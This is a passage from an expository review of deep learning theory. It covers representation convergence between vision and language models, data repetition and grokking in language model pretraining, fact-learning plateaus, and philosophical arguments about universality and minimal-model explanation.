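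Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer models by comparing 55 language models with DINOv2 on the small set. When they measured ability by knowledge and reasoning tests, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and agreement levelled off. When they used two measures of ability closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

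Short captions could explain some of the missing agreement, because they omit most of what a picture shows. Longer captions raised the scores, but on ImageNet pictures the scores stopped rising by the time captions reached 100 to 250 words. Even then, the correlation between the two models' full lists of distances was only 51–58% of the level reached by two vision models.

Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text group broad kinds of things similarly, with a match well above chance. Among the older models, more capable ones matched more closely. It is unsettled whether their overall geometry also converges. For fine distinctions within a category, Koepke and colleagues found consistent arrangements among vision models and among language models, but much less similarity between the two types.

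### What pictures and text have in common

The data may be one cause of the agreement. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert proved in 1996, shows that data must play some part. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to three. For every rule that gives yes for the fourth, another gives the same first three answers but no for the fourth. Averaged over all possible rules, any learner, however it is designed, is right half the time on the unseen input.

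Deep networks do much better than chance on real pictures, sounds and text, so their success must depend on regularities in those data. Since similar networks and training methods work for all three kinds of data, Simon and colleagues infer that the datasets share some of these regularities. This argument doesn't identify the regularities or imply that two successful learners must represent them in the same way.

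The power laws are well-known candidates. In many images, the strength of a pattern falls as a power of its spatial frequency, so broad patches of light and dark account for most of the variation and fine texture for little. Text follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the 100 most common would make up a little under half of all text. Simon and colleagues also mention hierarchical structure, in which small parts form larger ones, as edges form objects and words form phrases.

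Such power laws could help explain why networks agree mainly on coarse structure. In the solvable models of the previous sections, networks learn the strongest patterns first, and these are also the easiest to estimate from limited data. Koepke and colleagues found that the correlation between image and text representations was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest directions of each, and fell to 0.55 as they added weaker ones.

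A power law describes how quickly the strength of patterns falls, not what the patterns are. Photographs of animals and recordings of traffic could have the same spectrum even if no photograph corresponded to any sound. Explaining why the picture of a cat and the word "cat" have similar neighbours requires images and text to reflect the same facts about the world.

Huh and colleagues describe how this could work through co-occurrence, the tendency of some things to appear together. Their argument concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. For an ideal network of this type, the similarity between the representations of a and b is, up to a constant,

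log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. If red and green, equally common, appear together in only 0.5%, it is log 0.5, or about −0.69. When every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both networks should learn the same similarities.

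In a test using colours, Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 and used the counts to arrange the colours in space. They also took the arrangement of 20 colour words from language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the layout psychologists use to describe human colour perception. Colour is a favourable case because many facts about it appear in both pictures and words.

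The assumption that every event has one picture and one description is clearly false in general. A caption leaves out most of the scene, and no photograph expresses a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that networks trained on two kinds of data can agree only to the extent that the data share information. But missing information can't be the only obstacle, because agreement stopped improving in the caption-length experiments while the captions were still getting longer.

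Simon and colleagues cite this argument and a 2026 paper by Karkada and co-workers as evidence that shared representations may ultimately come from shared structure in data. Karkada is also one of Simon's co-authors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a representation depends on both the trained network and the inputs it is given, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the agreement by themselves.

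### What the training method adds

Two networks trained on identical data can reach the same loss with different representations. Suppose a network has to store two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and then reproduce them. Network A stores them unchanged. Network B stores 3x₁ and x₂, then divides the first by 3 at the output. In A, the input (0, 0) is at distance 1 from (1, 0) and distance 2 from (0, 2). In B, those distances are 3 and 2, so (0, 0) is now closer to (0, 2). More data would not remove this difference, because both networks already reproduce every input without error.

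Weight decay penalises large squared weights, so it pushes B towards A. For the first number, the squared input and output weights add up to 1 + 1 = 2 in A and to 9 + 1/9, about 9.1, in B. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks that reproduce their inputs. With weight decay, all the best solutions for a given dataset have the same distances. With very small steps and no weight decay, the starting weights continue to affect the distances however much data there is.

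The randomness of ordinary training can also favour one solution. According to Simon and colleagues, Ziyin and Chuang proved in 2025 that the implicit regularisation of stochastic gradient descent makes representations converge in deep linear networks. Simon and colleagues also mention a cause that doesn't involve training the features. In a layer of random features, the similarity between two inputs is an average over all the features, so two wide layers drawn from the same distribution agree by the law of large numbers. The typical difference shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so 100 times as many features make it ten times smaller. This averaging could explain some of the greater agreement among wide networks.

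Huh and colleagues suggest three further reasons why networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations are suitable when a network must solve many tasks, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one, and a bias towards simple solutions narrows the options further. These hypotheses are plausible, but the comparisons of trained models did not vary tasks, size and simplicity separately.

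The training objective may explain why networks agree about neighbours but not about distances. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive objectives in an idealised model with a limited number of possible inputs. Given enough data, both networks learn the same order of distances, but if the first has a squared distance of D between two inputs, the second has

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

where t is a fixed setting of the model. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 in the first network become about 0.79 and 1.73 in the second. The larger is four times the smaller in one network and only about 2.2 times in the other. Since the order never changes, both networks have exactly the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree, but CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

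That matches the broad pattern in comparisons of real models, but the proof requires strong assumptions. It also predicts perfect agreement about neighbours, and pairs of vision and language models fall far short of that. When Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that did not satisfy the assumptions of their theorems, the results contradicted several of the predictions.

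## What is seen in large training runs

Developers usually train large language models on so much text that most of it is used only once or a few times. In the earlier experiments, networks were trained on the same photographs or sums hundreds or thousands of times. Double descent and grokking both involve fitting the training examples closely, so both are unlikely in a single pass. Plateaus can occur without repeated data, but they may not be visible in the total loss.

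### Why scaling studies show no second peak

In published scaling studies, test loss falls as models grow, with no bump. Regularisation such as early stopping, which *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* points to, may help explain this. For language models, training on the text only once is probably just as important.

The most widely used scaling formula, the Chinchilla law, gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

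L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by a small model and by limited data. Both shrink as N and D grow, so the formula cannot produce a peak. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula assumes the model sees each token only once.

By a rough count, such a model is far from fitting its data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) takes 20 tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal amount. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss of a model with 800 million parameters at roughly 2.0 nats per token, or 2.9 bits. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have to store about 58 bits per parameter to memorise the part of its training text that it cannot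 predict. Song and Ye's small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their estimate comes from arithmetic tables and may not carry over exactly, but the required storage is more than 70 times as large, which leaves a wide margin for error.

### A small part of the text repeated many times

Real training datasets contain duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat high-quality sources on purpose. To study the effect of repetition, Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the text was new and 10% came from a small subset that the model saw repeatedly. Repetition did the most harm at intermediate numbers of repeats, and little harm when the subset was repeated only a few times or a very large number of times. The 800-million-parameter model did worst when about 100 million tokens were shown 100 times each, which raised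 its test loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so. The same count of bits supports this. Memorising 100 million tokens would take about 0.36 bits per parameter, nearly half of what Song and Ye's estimate allows. A billion tokens repeated 10 times would take 3.6 bits per parameter, far more than the estimate allows, while 10 million tokens repeated 1,000 times would take only 0.036.

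Memorising can lower the training loss even when it makes the model worse. Suppose a model memorises the repeated tenth of its training data, bringing the loss on that part to zero, but its loss on the rest rises from 2.0 to 2.2, the loss of a model half its size. The average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below the original 2.0.

When 90% of the tokens were repeats, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training. This is double descent over training time, which Nakkiran and colleagues had seen only with wrong labels. Text has no wrong labels, but its unpredictability may play a similar role. When 50% of the tokens were repeats, the rise and second fall became a long plateau. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* also kept repeats at 10% of the tokens and found that, for every model size, the loss was highest at an intermediate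 number of repeats.

The average loss understates some of the damage from repeated data. When 3% of tokens were repeated at the worst frequency, the models' overall test loss was as high as if they had lost at most 15% of their parameters. But when tested on copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times, some performed like models a third of their size. Their induction heads were also weaker, which fits the role of these heads in copying.

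### Whole collections read several times

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train on whole datasets more than once. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports that Muennighoff and co-workers found in 2023 that up to about four passes were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. In Muennighoff's scaling law, repeated tokens can lose their value, but additional passes never raise the loss.

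Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and found that extra passes could raise it. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

penalty = P × R × N/U

Here P is a fitted constant, R is the number of passes after the first, and U is the number of different tokens. Doubling the model's size or halving the text doubles the penalty. They also tested a more detailed version by training the model that each law predicted would be best given 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is lower for better models.

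| Scaling law | Recommended parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and co-workers | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The curve over training time often looks like ordinary overfitting. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), training loss kept falling while loss on held-out text fell and then rose. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data at one model size, and after fewer passes in larger models. Even where a second descent occurs, it may not last. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* found one in its larger image generators, but concludes that every sufficiently expressive generator eventually starts to memorise its training data again.

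Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether repeating data harms larger models more. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to what each study held fixed. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. Similarly, Lovelace's penalty grows tenfold when N does, but stays the same if U also grows tenfold. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from linear regression and experiments on language models.

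Chai and Xiong also measured how much new text would give the same improvement as the repeated text. A token in the second pass helped as much as 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

Stronger regularisation reduces the harm, as it does in regression. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the harm by about 70% by raising weight decay to ten times its standard value. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value, and that with properly tuned regularisation the loss fell steadily as models grew. Averaging the outputs of several models also helps. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower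 than one model of twice the width trained with the same computation.

The limits on repeating data also depend on the kind of training. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found across more than 2,000 runs that a scarce source could be reused 15 to 20 times when mixed with plentiful general text. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters, gain from repetition for longer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when fine-tuning on long worked solutions, many passes over a small set can work better than one pass over a larger set.

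### A search for grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Training made about one pass through the text. Li and colleagues studied ten checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at evenly spaced points in training, using 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

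They counted a training sample as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To date generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then found when the model began to answer each test question correctly and kept doing so. They removed the 10% of test questions that the model was most likely to have seen in training. They then grouped samples and questions by date and paired groups with similar content.

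Li and colleagues say that the original kind of grokking, in which a model memorises most of its data at about the same time and later improves on most test questions at about the same time, "cannot be found" in this run. They report "local grokking" instead. In the paired groups, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for text the model memorised later. Performance in mathematics and code improved only after the model had memorised many more samples than it needed for the other two areas.

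They also looked for a way to detect generalisation without test questions. For each training sample, they listed the most heavily used experts in each layer, then counted the edits needed to turn one sample's list into another's. After memorisation, the lists for samples from the same area became more alike, especially in the early layers, although they diverged in the last layer. Comparisons between mathematics and code showed no such trend. Across checkpoints, the average number of edits correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. However, there were at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points.

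This resembles grokking only loosely, mainly because the model never came close to fitting its training data. In one check, Li and colleagues varied the loss threshold for memorisation from 1.5 to 2.0. At those losses, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of only 14–22%, whereas Power and colleagues' networks had near-perfect training accuracy. Because OLMoE made roughly one pass through its training data, its loss on a sample could level off before it had trained on that sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the model combining what it had already learned, which many people would call generalisation.

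The sorting also makes the curves look more sudden. If a group contains only questions that the model starts to answer reliably at a certain checkpoint, accuracy on that group has to rise around that checkpoint, even if accuracy over all questions improves smoothly. Since the checkpoints are roughly 120,000 steps apart, the delays can only be approximate. The results show that performance on later tasks can improve while the loss on some training text barely changes, but not that a model overfits and then recovers.

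Other evidence is limited. Li and colleagues cite Lv and colleagues, who studied grokking of a copying task in a transformer with 162 million parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. *Not All Explanations* reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, citing work by Dziri and colleagues. Li and colleagues examined only one model, and their measure relies on expert lists, which ordinary dense transformers do not have. They propose building an equivalent measure for dense models in future work.

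### Plateaus in public checkpoints

Gopalani and Hu tested Pythia and OLMo for side effects of a plateau, not for the plateau itself. They gave four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, 100 simple science questions and had each generate eight tokens per answer. The average similarity between hidden states at different positions rose from 0.4 to 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many answers were one repeated token, such as a line break.

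In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. Step 150 is the earliest public checkpoint, so Gopalani and Hu could not see the rise. These models therefore share an early state with the small transformers, but they were learning many tasks at once, so any plateau on a single task would be hard to see.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, isolated one such task, recalling facts about people. They invented people with six attributes each, including a birthplace and an employer, and wrote many differently worded biographies of them. They trained a transformer with about 44 million parameters on these biographies, then measured its loss only on the attributes in biographies it had not seen. The architecture and training recipe were close to standard.

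The model first learned how common each attribute value was. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, its loss on them would be log 100, about 4.6, the lowest possible without information about individuals. The loss then stayed at this level for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model started to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. The same pattern appeared with other model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, and even with a recurrent design in place of attention.

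Zucchet and colleagues trained new models using attention patterns from different stages of an earlier run. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau, but patterns from roughly the first thousand steps slowed learning more than the starting patterns did. Early in training, the model attends to words that show which attribute comes next and gives little attention to the person's name. As a result, the error in a predicted birthplace barely reaches the part of the network that should store facts about that person.

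The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often in the data than others, but the model then learned the rare people more slowly. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later shortened the plateau while avoiding much of that slowdown. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that models trained on natural text also go through plateaus like this whenever a task depends on forming a new circuit.

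### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

"Emergent abilities" are skills that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger or train for longer. Schaeffer and co-workers argued that the scoring method can create this impression. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and three models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If only fully correct answers count, the models score 0.1%, 3% and 35%. Their loss per token falls much more evenly, from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11. Accuracy plots exaggerate the steepness of grokking in a similar way.

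The objection doesn't cover every sudden change. Zucchet and colleagues found a plateau even though they measured loss for most of their analysis, partly because it tends to change more consistently as models grow. The length of the transition depended more on the data than on model size, and they suggest that this could make abilities seem to emerge with scale. For example, if a plateau lasts 10,000 steps, a small model trained for 8,000 steps will lack the skill and a large one trained for 12,000 may have it, even though the small model could have learned it with more training.

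These two explanations are compatible, and each ability has to be tested separately. If the score causes the jump, the probability of the right answer should change smoothly with model size. If a plateau causes it, the loss on that task should drop at some point during training, and a small model should gain the ability if trained for longer. Zucchet and colleagues' experiment supports the second explanation for invented biographies, but it does not show which one explains any particular ability of a large commercial model.

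### What unpublished runs leave open

The developers of leading models publish few training curves, so outsiders cannot check how common these behaviours are in the largest runs. Even a published curve of the total loss might not show damage to a model's ability to copy or a plateau in learning one kind of fact. Detecting these would require frequent checkpoints or a record of the loss on separate tasks.

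To judge whether a model is in the range where repetition does harm, outsiders would also need to know how many times the model was trained on each source. A published scaling curve may hide a peak, because it usually shows one final loss per model and may omit runs that the developer stopped or adjusted. The absence of a second peak therefore shows that well-tuned training avoids it, but not how often developers encountered one while tuning.

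## Does shared behaviour point to a simple explanation?

Outsiders can examine only some of the networks that people train, so a general theory of training has to cover many networks that nobody has measured. Simon and colleagues think that shared behaviour makes such a theory more likely. Their argument takes up only a few sentences of their paper and has four steps:

1. Many networks that differ in architecture, data or training method show the same behaviour.
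2. A behaviour that many systems share should depend mainly on the features that all of them have.
3. A description of those features alone is simpler than a full description of any one system.
4. A simple explanation may therefore exist, and theorists should look for it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If replacing convolution with attention leaves the behaviour unchanged, the behaviour doesn't depend on that choice, at least in the range tested. But several networks can show the same behaviour for different reasons, and the argument relies on this being unlikely.

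How strongly a shared behaviour suggests a common cause depends on how likely each network would be to show it anyway. Suppose a common cause would always produce the behaviour, and without one each network would show it half the time. Finding it in five independent networks is then 32 times as probable with a common cause as without. If each network would show it nine times out of ten anyway, the ratio is only 1.7. Many processes can produce a curve with a bump or a flat stretch, so finding such a curve in five networks is fairly weak evidence of a common cause. Networks are much less likely to agree on an exact number by coincidence.

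### Phenomena and the readings behind them

The argument also depends on the behaviour being real. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes phenomena, which theories explain, from data, which are evidence for phenomena. Its main example is the melting point of lead. Repeated thermometer readings of the same sample differ slightly, because each depends on the purity of the lead, how the thermometer works, when somebody reads it and many other factors. The experimenter averages the readings and reports a melting point of, say, 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but no single theory could explain why a particular reading had the value it did. *Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) restates the distinction and defends it against critics.

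A recorded loss curve is data in this sense. Its small ups and downs depend on the random starting weights and the order of the batches, and theorists don't need to explain them. The peak in test error near the interpolation threshold is a phenomenon. Simon and colleagues want their theory to leave out detail for a similar reason, and note that a map that showed the world in full detail would be as large as the world.

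Averaging works for lead if the small causes of scatter are independent and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. Random starting weights may fit that description, but averaging can't remove the difference between a ResNet and a transformer, because that difference isn't measurement error. A phenomenon also doesn't have to be universal to be real. Lead has a melting point even though tin melts at a different temperature, about 232 °C. Repeated runs of one network can therefore establish a phenomenon, but the argument from shared behaviour requires one that persists across different kinds of network.

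### What fluids and magnets share

Physics has a well-understood case of this. A fluid in a sealed container separates into liquid and vapour. As it warms, the two densities approach each other, and at a critical temperature T_c the difference disappears. Just below T_c,

density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.326

The critical temperature is about 647 K for water and 290 K for xenon, but the exponent is the same. It is also the same for magnets whose atoms can point in only two opposite directions, with magnetisation in place of the density difference. In all these materials, getting eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the density difference or magnetisation.

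Sums of random numbers illustrate how such different materials can agree. Adding many independent draws from any ordinary distribution in pairs, and dividing each sum by √2, keeps the variance the same but halves the excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is zero for a bell curve. Excess kurtosis starts at −2 for coin tosses and −1.2 for numbers spread evenly over an interval. After ten rounds of adding and dividing, the two distributions are almost identical, and both have an excess kurtosis within 0.002 of zero.

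Renormalisation treats a magnet in a similar way. A physicist replaces each block of atoms with a single averaged atom, works out how the blocks affect one another, and repeats this with larger blocks. Near the critical temperature T_c, most details of the forces between atoms fade, as the kurtosis did, while the distance from T_c grows. In three dimensions, each doubling of the block length multiplies that distance by about 3.0 and the suitably rescaled magnetisation by about 1.43. A magnet three times as far from T_c must therefore have 1.43 times the magnetisation, so 3.0^β = 1.43 and β ≈ 0.326.

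If the forces have a short range, these two factors depend only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the material. A fluid has the same symmetry as the magnet because each small region can be denser or less dense than average, just as each atom in the magnet can point one way or the other. β is about 0.37 in magnets whose atoms can point in any direction, and 0.125 in a two-dimensional magnet whose atoms can point only two ways. Physicists call a group of systems that agree in this way a universality class.

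Deep learning has a partial counterpart in the study of very large networks. Many theorists already believe that a practical network roughly approximates an ideal network of infinite size, much as an engineer's mesh approximates a metal beam. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. A finer mesh takes more computation and brings the answer closer to the ideal. Similarly, the effects of finite width would shrink as networks grow. Imbue (2026) notes that infinite-width approximations have become meaningful at widths of 10,000, where a correction of one over the width is only 0.01%.

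Engineers already use this. A scheme called maximal update parameterisation adjusts the learning rate and the starting weights to the network's width, which keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as transformers get wider. Engineers can therefore tune a narrow network and reuse the setting in a wide one. The hypothesis remains unproven, and Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide.

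All of this relates networks of one design to larger networks of the same design. Renormalisation also relates different systems, such as water and magnets, but deep learning has no accepted operation that turns a convolutional network and a transformer into the same large-scale description. Deep learning also has no shared exponent like β, because scaling exponents differ between datasets. Physicists can predict which changes will move a material into another class, whereas Simon and colleagues list the "universality classes" of representations among their open questions.

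Fluids and magnets share their exponent only near the critical temperature, which experimenters have to set carefully. Grokking could therefore still have a simple, general explanation, even though it appears only with a well-chosen amount of data.

### Explaining why details are irrelevant

A minimal model is a highly simplified model that reproduces the large-scale behaviour of real systems. Philosophers disagree about how such models explain that behaviour. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that the explanation comes from an account of why the details that distinguish the systems make no difference, rather than from features the model shares with them. For fluids and magnets, renormalisation is meant to supply that account.

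On this view, the peak in least-squares regression explains the peak in a ResNet only if somebody can show why depth, convolution and learned features don't matter to it. The rival view appeals to common features, so it would be enough to find in the ResNet whatever produces the peak in regression, such as directions in which the training data hardly vary. Simon and colleagues write of "the features common to *all* such systems", which fits the rival view, but their comparison with renormalisation suggests the first view, which explains shared behaviour by showing that the differing details are irrelevant.

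Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice's view may reduce to the rival one. One way to put the objection is that if the details of several systems are all irrelevant, that irrelevance is itself a feature the systems share. Lange also denies that explaining a behaviour by common features requires explaining why those features are so widespread. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalisation cannot, at least by itself, answer the questions that Batterman and Rice set for it, including why the omitted details are irrelevant and why such different systems have features in common.

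*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes that scientists may use an idealised model to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class. This test is hard to apply in deep learning. Researchers often decide that a simple model and a network belong together because their curves look alike, but the model can't then explain that resemblance without separate evidence that they belong together. Kumar and colleagues found such evidence when they lowered a network's output multiplier and the delay in grokking disappeared, as their account of lazy and rich training predicted.

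### Likeness that comes from the measure

Some shared behaviour may come only from how researchers measure it. Similarity scores for representations depend heavily on the chosen metric, and in the Imbue interview Kunin warns that quite dissimilar objects can look very similar in high dimensions, so "we might be fooling ourselves". Averaging also creates regularities, and Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities most likely to obey laws are aggregates over many weights or examples. If an experimenter added up 1,000 unrelated quantities in each of many networks, the sums would follow a bell curve, as the coin tosses did, regardless of what the networks had learned.

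Aggregates can still be informative. Pressure is an average over molecules, yet too much of it bursts a pipe. The test loss is also an average, and it matters to anyone who relies on the network's predictions. Sharpness summarises millions of curvatures in one number, which predicts when gradient descent will start to oscillate. We have more reason to trust a measure if it predicts something other than itself. Researchers can also check whether the pattern disappears in untrained networks or scrambled data.

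In the interview, Simon thinks networks will turn out to learn similar representations by some measures but not by others, so the choice of measure matters more than a yes or no answer. He thinks a useful measure will probably have to capture which functions a simple model, such as a linear one, could easily learn from the representation, which would tie similarity to what the representation can be used for.

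### Behaviour that polynomials share

A behaviour can also be too widespread to reveal much about neural networks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that double descent, the success of overparameterised models and benign overfitting are not unique to deep learning or especially mysterious. A model shows benign overfitting if it can fit pure noise perfectly but still predicts well when trained on structured data. Wilson adds that other researchers have found grokking and scaling laws in linear models too.

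Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty

Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x^10 costs 512 times as much as an equal one on x. If the data lie on a straight line, the model uses a straight line, although it could use 150 powers of x. If the data are noise, it uses as many as it needs to fit them. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias: the model rules nothing out but prefers simple solutions. In another demonstration, a Gaussian process fitted CIFAR-10 photographs with many wrong labels perfectly and still classified new ones reasonably well.

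He also points to theorems that predate the puzzle by decades. One of them limits the test error of a trained model that somebody can compress to C bits. With n independent training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that fits every training example and compresses to 2,000 bits has a test error of at most about 12%. If the labels are random choices among ten classes, a network that fits them all has to store about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107%, which guarantees nothing, as it should. The same architecture can therefore fit noise and still have a guarantee when it is trained on real photographs. Wilson cites work that used a bound of this kind to show that the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters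 is at most 16.6%.

This challenges the argument from shared behaviour by applying the same reasoning. If networks, polynomials and Gaussian processes all overfit benignly, then benign overfitting depends on what they have in common, which does not include layers or attention. There is a simple explanation, but it comes from general statistics and is not specific to deep learning.

Simon and colleagues can fairly reply that this supports their reasoning, since the shared behaviour led to a simple account. They can also say the account is incomplete. The theorem takes the compressed size as given and doesn't explain why training finds networks that compress well. Simon and colleagues think explaining this will require studying the training process closely. Wilson agrees that it is an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

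The two sides disagree about where to look for the answer. Wilson doubts that the optimiser plays a major part. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised competitively with those trained by stochastic gradient descent. By the argument from shared behaviour, if networks generalise well whether they are found by gradient descent or random guessing, good generalisation can't depend mainly on gradient descent. A mechanics of training would then explain how networks reach a solution quickly, but not why the solution is good. However, guessing is far too slow for practical networks, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to large ones.

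Wilson does consider some shared features of neural networks distinctive, including representation learning, the unusual range of problems on which a single architecture works, and mode connectivity. In mode connectivity, simple curves often connect two separately trained networks, with almost no training loss anywhere along the way. Researchers had expected such networks to occupy isolated low points of the loss, with high loss between them. They also found that networks at different points on a curve make different predictions on new examples. Few other models behave like this, so explaining mode connectivity would reveal more about neural networks in particular.

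### Networks built to the same recipe

Simon and colleagues write that universal phenomena have increasingly appeared as applied deep learning has "converged on best practices". The reason could simply be that most laboratories train transformers with similar optimisers on text from the same websites. Shared behaviour would still depend on shared features, but those features would include most of the training recipe, and describing them would be hardly simpler than describing one network.

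Simon and colleagues compare universality in deep learning with convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems evolve similar solutions. Biologists can claim convergence only after ruling out inheritance. Dolphins descend from land mammals, so they must have evolved their streamlined shape separately from sharks. Today's language models, by contrast, mostly descend from a transformer design published in 2017, so their similarities may be inherited.

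Unlike biologists, though, experimenters can build unrelated systems. Double descent occurs in linear classifiers and grokking in Gaussian processes, neither of which is built or trained like a transformer. The objection is therefore weaker for those behaviours than for similarities among large language models. Training large models with unusual designs could weaken it there too, but that is expensive.

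A common recipe also helps research. In the interview, Simon says that large models were harder to study while people were still working out how to train them, and that the methods are now fairly reproducible. But a reproducible result may still hold for only one recipe. Successful recipes are also a selected sample. Their similarities may show what a network needs to work, but to confirm that, researchers would have to compare them with failed recipes, which get much less attention. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this limit in exchange for a simple account of the networks that matter in practice.

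### One curve from two causes

Different causes can easily produce the same curve. Simon and colleagues list several rival explanations for the scaling law, and simplified versions of two of them give the same formula.

In one explanation, the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface. A network with N parameters divides the surface into a number of cells proportional to N and gives one answer per cell. The width of a cell falls as N^(−1/10), so the loss falls as N^(−0.1) if the error is proportional to the width. In the other, the task requires many separate skills, and the share of cases that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−1.1). A network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N, starting with the most common. The share of cases that need the remaining skills falls as N^(−0.1).

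The two networks share both the formula and the exponent, but the dimension of the surface determines the exponent in one, and the frequencies of the skills determine it in the other. Looking at individual cases would tell them apart, though measuring the exponent more precisely wouldn't. As N grows, answers improve gradually everywhere in the network that divides a surface into cells, while in the network that learns skills, the answers to each kind of question switch from wrong to right at a particular size.

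Defenders of the argument can point out that different causes are normal in physics too. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* describes a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic, and stresses that their causes and mechanisms can be very different. For example, the forces in water differ from those in a magnet. A general fact about saddle points may likewise explain loss plateaus, regardless of which part of the network is slow.

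That reply works only if the differences are irrelevant to the behaviour. Replacing water with xenon leaves β unchanged, but a change that shortens one kind of plateau may have little effect on another, so at least their lengths need different explanations. The reply is more convincing for networks whose curves also respond in the same way to interventions.

### Whether the common cause is the data

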